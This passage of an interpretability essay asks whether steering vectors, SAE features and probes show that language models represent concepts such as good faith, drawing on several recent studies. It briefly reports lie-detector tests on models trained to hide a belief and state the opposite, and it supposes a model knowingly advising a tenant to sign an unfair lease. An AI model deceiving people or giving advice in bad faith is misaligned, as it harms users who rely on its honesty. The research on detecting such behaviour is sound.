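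Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the target cases reduced these side effects but did not eliminate them. The side effects also depended on the model and the method, so a vector that seems to have none in Qwen may have some in Llama. For good faith, the obvious side effect to check for would be flattery. A model that cooperated more because it was more eager to please would also choose " green" more often, but it might be less willing to tell its partner an unwelcome truth.

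Reasoning performance changed by less than 2% on average in these tests, which seems to contradict the 20-point loss with Auto Steer. The methods may explain the difference. Siu and colleagues normally discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary prompts, while Auto Steer had no such filter. Their main reasoning tests were also multiple-choice, so they may have missed damage to longer reasoning.

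### What steering can show that a prompt can't

A model interprets a prompt in light of everything else in the text and can apply it differently at every token. This flexibility makes prompts good at controlling a model, but it also means they reveal little about how the model works. If a model plays fairly when prompted to, the fair play alone doesn't show whether it drew on a concept of fairness, imitated a fair-minded character or just followed an instruction to pick the cooperative project.

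Steering adds a known vector at a known place in the model without changing the prompt, so a researcher can break the vector into components and study them. Kocielnik and colleagues found that prompts produced a similar ordering of their methods, so prompting alone could have revealed the gap between choices and self-description. But it could not have shown that nearly perpendicular directions drive choices and self-description, or that the apparent exception depended mostly on quantities. Steering failures are also easier to interpret, since a prompt can fail just because it was badly worded. If the good-faith direction had had no more effect than random ones, that would have counted against Chojnacki's interpretation.

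Even so, a direction need not have one fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task but, when added together, steered the model toward an unrelated one. Because these vectors were deliberately trained to behave this way, they show that such behavior is possible, but not that it is typical of SAE features or difference-of-means vectors. They are still a reason to repeat the controls at every strength, since a direction that makes a model fairer at one strength may do something different at twice that strength.

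## When does a change in behaviour show that a concept is represented?

If adding a direction changes a model's behaviour, the direction can influence its output. To conclude that the model represents a concept, we also need evidence that the direction carries information about the concept and that the model relies on this information without steering.

Written out in full, the argument from Chojnacki's result to a concept of good faith looks like this:

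1. The feature's direction carries information about good faith.
2. Adding the direction makes the model cooperate more.
3. If adding a direction changes a choice, the model normally uses that direction to make the choice.
4. If a model uses information about good faith to make a choice, it represents good faith.
5. So Llama 3 represents good faith and uses it when it plays the game.

The experiment supports the claim that adding the direction increases cooperation, if the main text gives the signs correctly. The feature's label gives some reason to think that the direction carries information, although the label covers both good and bad faith. Whether using information amounts to representing something is a philosophical question. The weakest step is inferring from steering that the model normally uses the direction, because steering can change a choice through a mechanism the model doesn't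 normally use.

### Readable, sufficient and used

Suppose you want to know what controls the heating in an office. The electricity meter shows whether the heating is on, but changing its reading won't warm the room. Joining two wires behind the boiler will start the heating, but nobody normally joins them. You can tell that the system uses the thermostat because disconnecting it stops the heating from responding to cold mornings.

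The same distinctions apply to a direction in a model:

| Claim about good faith | Test | Evidence for feature 30,695 |
|---|---|---|
| Readable: the activations indicate whether someone is dealing fairly | Predict it from activations on new texts | Only the texts on which the feature is most active |
| Sufficient: adding the direction changes the choice | Steer | Defection falls from about 70% to 47% |
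| Used: the model relies on the direction without steering | Remove or replace it on ordinary prompts | None reported |

A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another. Glover's direction both detected deception and steered models away from it. However, Glover notes that other researchers have found directions that detect deception but don't work for steering.

Even reading a concept from a model's activations is less reliable than it looks. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite. They used the models' written reasoning and new tasks to check that the models held these beliefs. When models were prompted to lie, detectors that used activations worked better on more capable models, but they did much worse on these 13 models.

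A simple formula shows why steering can't establish use. Let z be the feature's strength on a prompt, and suppose that the log-odds of defecting depend on it in a straight line:

log-odds = k + s·z

Steering measures the slope s, which is the change in the log-odds of defection per unit of the direction added. The feature's contribution to an ordinary choice is s·z, where z is the feature's normal strength on that prompt. Suppose that adding 10 units lowers the log-odds by 1.0, so s is −0.1, and that z is 0.2 on the game prompt. The feature then contributes only −0.02. Removing it would raise defection from 70% to about 70.4%, even though adding 10 units lowers defection to below 50%.

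To test whether the model normally uses the feature, a researcher can set it to zero on prompts where it is naturally active and see whether the choice changes. They can also patch in activations from a different prompt. Suppose the model cooperates with a partner described as having kept a difficult promise and defects against one described as having broken it. The researcher can swap only the component along the good-faith direction between the two prompts. If the model uses that direction to choose, its two choices should move towards each other.

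Subtracting a large multiple of the direction, as Chojnacki did, is not the same as removing it, because it goes past zero.

Removing a feature can also mislead, for example when other features are redundant with it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in a small Qwen model, labelled for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When all three were subtracted at that strength, the model sometimes wrote a recipe with its usual headings but with codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of ingredients.

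This kind of text appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions disturbed the activations by a similar amount. It never appeared in 360 answers with other sets of three features. The pushes were strong and most answers didn't show the effect, but the result shows that testing features one at a time can miss what they do together. Even if removing the good-faith feature changed nothing, Llama 3 might still use information about good faith from other features.

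### What else does representation require?

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into experiments on language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for a task, and the activations could in principle get the property wrong.

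For information, Harding asks whether a probe can predict the property on inputs that it wasn't trained on. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between the property Z and the activations h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the deals in a set are fair, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's average prediction loss is at least as large as the remaining uncertainty, so if the loss is 0.4 bits, the activations carry at least 0.6 bits of information about fairness.

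To test whether a model uses information about a property, we can make that property harder to read from the activations while leaving other properties alone. If the model uses the information, its performance should get worse in a way specific to that property. Harding gives the example of a model choosing the verb after "the man with the children". Suppose it normally gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, this is evidence that the model uses it. If the model instead switches to "was", the change is unrelated to number.

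By this standard, many steering results are hard to interpret because nobody has checked what else the intervention changed. A direction for fairness might also carry information about politeness or price. No one can check every property, so Harding suggests training probes for the plausible ones, comparing the intervention with random interventions of the same size, and using inputs that have one property but not the others. If two properties almost always occur together in the training data, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

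The usual methods of removal and patching only approximate this ideal. One removal method is to train a linear probe for the property, delete the probe's direction from the activations, and repeat until no linear probe can detect the property. This can also delete information about related properties, and a more complex probe may still recover the original one. Patching from another prompt is cleaner if the two prompts differ only in the property of interest, but it depends on the model having represented the other prompt correctly.

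#### Why errors matter

Harding uses the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to illustrate how a model's representation can be wrong. Suppose a model judges the sentence ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Changing only the word's part of speech to "noun" in the model's activations should then make the model more likely to call the sentence grammatical. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the word.

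A representation differs from information because it can be false. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that something can carry the information that a statement is true only if the statement is true. On this view, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only when there is one, whereas a person can believe there is a fire when there isn't.

Two papers question whether the possibility of error needs its own condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes accuracy and use among its criteria, and calls Harding's requirement redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a list of criteria for diagnosing representation can leave misrepresentation out. It also criticises Harding's account for making representation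 relative to a task, which makes the account less suitable as a general theory.

For good faith, however, it is useful to look for errors whether or not they belong in the definition. A model that represents the concept and a model that only responds to the word will usually behave the same way when the word fits the situation, but differently when the word is misleading or missing. A model is also likely to make mistakes in those cases.

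### Wrongly taking a deal to be fair

Suppose a landlord offers a tenant $100 off the monthly rent in return for taking over "routine upkeep". A later clause defines routine upkeep to include replacing the roof. The tenant pastes the contract into a chat and asks whether to accept, and the model recommends signing. Assume that a well-tested probe can read from the activations whether the model takes the deal to be fair. There are at least three explanations of the bad advice:

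| Explanation | Probe reads | Effect of changing the reading to "unfair" |
|---|---|---|
| The model missed the clause and took the deal to be fair | fair | It advises against signing |
| Fairness plays no part in the advice | fair | None |
| The model took the deal to be unfair but recommended it anyway | unfair | Nothing to change |

A model might advise a tenant to sign a lease with an unfair clause that makes the tenant pay to replace the roof. An incorrect representation of the deal explains this bad advice only if the model missed the clause. A model that noticed the unfairness and still recommended signing may have represented the deal accurately. It might have been acting in bad faith, or it might have concluded that the tenant could break the lease before the roof needed replacing.

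A direction that discouraged signing would also turn the bad advice into good advice. Testing the opposite mistake helps rule this out. Suppose the model rejects a fair lease because a standard clause mentions "bad faith". Changing the reading to "fair" should make the model recommend signing. If the direction improves the advice in both cases, it must affect something closer to the deal's fairness than a general tendency to say no.

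Feature 30,695 is active on both good and bad faith, so it probably couldn't misclassify a deal as one or the other. It could respond when good faith isn't at issue, for instance to a film called *Bad Faith*. But it would contain no classification of the landlord's offer as good or bad faith for an intervention to correct.

The investment game is also a poor place to look for errors. Harding's tests measure whether the model's output becomes better or worse for a task, and the stated task is to earn money, so making the model cooperate arguably worsens its performance. The model could, however, be wrong about which project is the cooperative one. A researcher could look for histories in which Llama confuses the projects and test whether correcting the confusion changes its choice.

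A model could pass all of Harding's tests and still be dishonest. The tests concern how parts of a model represent properties of the input, such as the landlord's fairness, not whether the model itself is disposed to deal fairly.

### Steering as a change in belief

The best argument for inferring representation from steering is that simple directions work so often. If concepts had no stable place in a model's activations, we would not expect averaging activations over a few hundred texts to produce a direction that both detects a behaviour and changes it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They argue that a model behaves as if it believed in various concepts to different degrees, such as "I am answering as a psychopath", and that prompts and steering both change these degrees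 of belief.

The idea comes from Bayes' rule, under which one multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by a number that measures the strength of the new evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In the theory, examples in the prompt provide evidence and steering changes the prior:

log o(c|x) = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

The left side is the log-odds of concept c given the prompt x. On the right, m is the steering strength and a is the effect of one unit of steering. The constant b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt, γ sets how much evidence they provide, and α makes each additional example count for less.

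With invented values of a = 2, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, a model without steering or examples shows the behaviour 1.8% of the time. Without steering, the rate reaches 50% at 64 examples, where the right side equals zero. One unit of steering moves the starting point from −4 to −2, so reaching 50% takes only 16 examples. Near 50%, a small increase in either steering or the number of examples can change the behaviour a lot.

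Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They used three Dark Triad personas and two others, based on moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They gave the model up to 128 examples of answers in character, then asked whether a new statement was something it would say. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities across the five personas.

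The questions also control for the possibility that a vector simply makes one answer word more likely. "Yes" was the in-character answer to half of the statements and "No" to the other half, so a vector that only favoured "Yes" would help on one half and hurt on the other. A vector can favour the in-character answer on both halves only if its effect depends on what the statement means, or at least on some feature of its wording. This is better evidence than a test in which the model chooses between " green" and " blue" and " green" is always the cooperative choice.

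Calling the result a change in belief is more debatable. Bigelow and colleagues assume that concepts correspond to directions and that the probability of an in-character answer equals the belief in the concept. If both assumptions were true, the formula should fit well, but it would also fit other systems in which steering and examples contribute separately to the logits. They also fitted the formula to averages over many questions, which can follow a smooth curve even when the individual answers don't.

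According to the formula, if steering in the good-faith experiment changes only a prior, it should shift the log-odds of defecting by the same amount in all 64 histories, whatever evidence each history provides. Chojnacki's existing data could be used to test this. But a constant push on the word " green" would produce the same uniform shift, so finding one would support the belief account only if steering still favoured cooperation when the colours were swapped.

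The account has limits that matter for SAE features. Bigelow and colleagues tested only difference-of-means vectors and concepts with two options. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and the pattern no longer held at large strengths. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that those models may represent belief in a more complicated way, or that the vectors failed to capture it.

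### One direction with several effects

Hewitt's four-task vector makes it look absurd to infer representation from steering alone. The vector produces negative sentiment at one strength and three other behaviours at other strengths. If the good-faith result were enough to show that the model has a concept of good faith, the same reasoning would imply that the direction of Hewitt's vector represents four unrelated concepts.

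Hewitt uses the experiments to challenge two assumptions that Anthropic's Chris Olah set out in 2024. The first is that the length of a vector along a direction reflects how intense a concept is, or how confident the model is that it is present. The second is that adding two directions combines their concepts. The four-task vector is a counterexample to the first assumption, and a pair of vectors whose sum steers toward an unrelated task is a counterexample to the second.

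These vectors could be called artificial, because Hewitt trained them to have this effect. Hewitt doesn't think SAE features and difference-of-means vectors are more natural, since the average of many activations is also an odd object and optimised vectors often steer better. Anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

The reply still has some merit, because an optimised vector may trigger a reaction that no ordinary text would cause. But that is a reason to study what happens on ordinary text, and it doesn't support an argument that relies on steering alone. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave simply, so the experiments don't conflict with Bigelow and colleagues' results. A response can be nearly linear over a modest range of steering strengths and quite different beyond it.

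SAE features can behave in a similar way without anyone training them to. In the clearest case from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, a feature in Gemma 2 2B is labelled for disclaimers about being an AI and comparisons with humans. They subtracted it at a strength of 200 and asked the model introspective questions, such as what fascinates it:

| Measure | No steering | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|
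| Answers with a disclaimer | 97.2% | 61.1% |
| Answers written mainly as "we" | 5.6% | 100% |

The fall in disclaimers fits the label, but the label gives no reason to expect that the model would start calling itself "we". The steered answers had about as varied a vocabulary as unsteered ones, so the change wasn't just a breakdown in the model's writing. As with the disclaimer feature in Qwen, the label describes when the feature is active but not everything it causes.

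It is hard to say how common such switches are. A screen of 50 features in the Qwen model turned up no other coherent ones, but most of the strengths that changed Qwen's style also made its text repetitive. Another feature in the same model, for humans making art, behaved much as one would hope. Philosophical vocabulary rose steadily with the feature's strength and levelled off only near the highest strengths.

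Single neurons, the network's basic units, can also have labels that don't describe their effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. Someone who saw only the texts might look for a strange concept linking passwords and the Bible, when the neuron is just promoting a common first name.

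A direction's meaning can also depend on the role the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* built vectors for the same traits under different personas and found that they differed from the default assistant's vectors. The differences showed up in both steering and probe performance. A good-faith direction that works when Llama answers as an assistant may therefore work less well when Llama plays a ruthless negotiator, which is when one would most want to use it.

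### A scholar from the year 1500

Language models can say that the Earth orbits the Sun and then deny it when they play Aristotle. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* whether role-play changes only what a model says or also what it represents as true. According to a LessWrong post about the study, their main comparison is between claims that are false by modern standards but that the historical figure would have believed, and false claims on the same topics that the figure would not have believed. If a truth probe moves toward "true" only for the claims the figure would have believed, its output depends on the persona and the probe is not merely becoming less accurate.

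A probe's reading can change with a persona even when it has little to do with the model's answer. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The probes' readings moved in the same direction, but this doesn't establish that the persona changed the answers by changing what the models represented as true.

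Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations, and the persona's effect on the answers fell by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a persona raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, reducing that effect by 13% would still leave the share at about 57%.

The gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses is even clearer with a second probe, trained at the position where the model gives its answer. Its readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, so they could statistically account for roughly 67% to 88% of the variation. Yet the probe's direction was responsible for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect on the answers. The persona may change the truth reading and the answer separately, which would make the two correlate even if the reading had little influence on the answer.

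Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less sure of the mechanism. The tests covered only linear probes, so a more complicated copy of the information might still drive the answers. Several directions might also carry the information, as with the three features in Qwen. It is also unclear whether the models use the same truth directions when they answer ordinary factual questions, because the removal concerned only the persona's influence. Removing the directions while the models answer such questions, and checking whether they make more mistakes, would help settle this.

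For good faith, adding probe evidence to the steering result wouldn't be enough to show that a concept of fairness controls the model's choice. Suppose a researcher trained a fairness probe on Llama 3 and found that it output "fair" whenever the model chose green. The probe might be detecting a consequence of the decision, and steering might be changing which colour the model chooses without acting on a concept of fairness.

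### Following the effect through the network

Tracing a steering effect can show which path it takes through a model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this for refusal in small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They treated each model as a network of connections between its attention components, its other processing blocks and its output. They then compared steered and unsteered runs on identical text and estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference.

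To check a set of connections C, they steered the model but reset every connection outside C to its unsteered value. The score is the share of the steering effect that survives:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Here m is the difference between the logits of the steered model's preferred next token and the unsteered model's. In Gemma 2 2B, about 900 of the 8,790 connections from the steered layer onward were enough to keep 85% of the effect. The proportions were similar in the other models. The remaining connections had almost no effect by themselves. Refusal steering therefore works through a fairly specific part of the network rather than slightly disrupting all of it.

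Cheng and colleagues also compared three ways of building a refusal vector. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but they worked through largely the same connections. A set of connections found with one vector preserved most of another vector's effect, while random sets twice as large preserved less than 10% of it.

A good-faith direction and an honesty direction could have a low cosine and still change behaviour in the same way, which complicates the use of cosines to decide whether two directions represent the same thing. Cheng and colleagues set 85% to 96% of the numbers in a vector to zero and kept most of its effect, so much of a typical vector seems irrelevant to what it does. If two vectors share a part that makes up a tenth of each vector's squared length and the rest is unrelated, their cosine is 0.1, even if the shared part produces all of the effect.

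The traced connections also show that refusal steering mostly changed the values, which an attention head copies from the tokens it attends to, rather than the queries and keys, which determine how much it attends to each token. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention scores at their unsteered levels, steering performance dropped by only 8.83%.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the refusal feature lowered accuracy under harm pressure by changing what certain attention heads attended to. The models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but this difference suggests that adding a refusal vector may not reproduce what a model does when it refuses or redirects without steering. Cheng and colleagues traced the effects of the added vector. Testing whether the same connections produce ordinary refusals would require resetting them while an unsteered model processes a harmful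 request.

The method would suit the investment game well, because m could be the logit of " green" minus the logit of " blue". If most of the good-faith effect remained when only the direct connection from the steered layer to the output was kept, the vector would mainly be changing the logits of the colour words directly. If the effect depended on heads that copy information from the payoff sentences, it would be more plausible that the vector is linked to the meaning of the choice. The researcher could then stop steering and replace what those heads copy with values from a prompt with the payoffs swapped. If Llama normally uses that information to find the cooperative project, its choice should shift toward the other colour.
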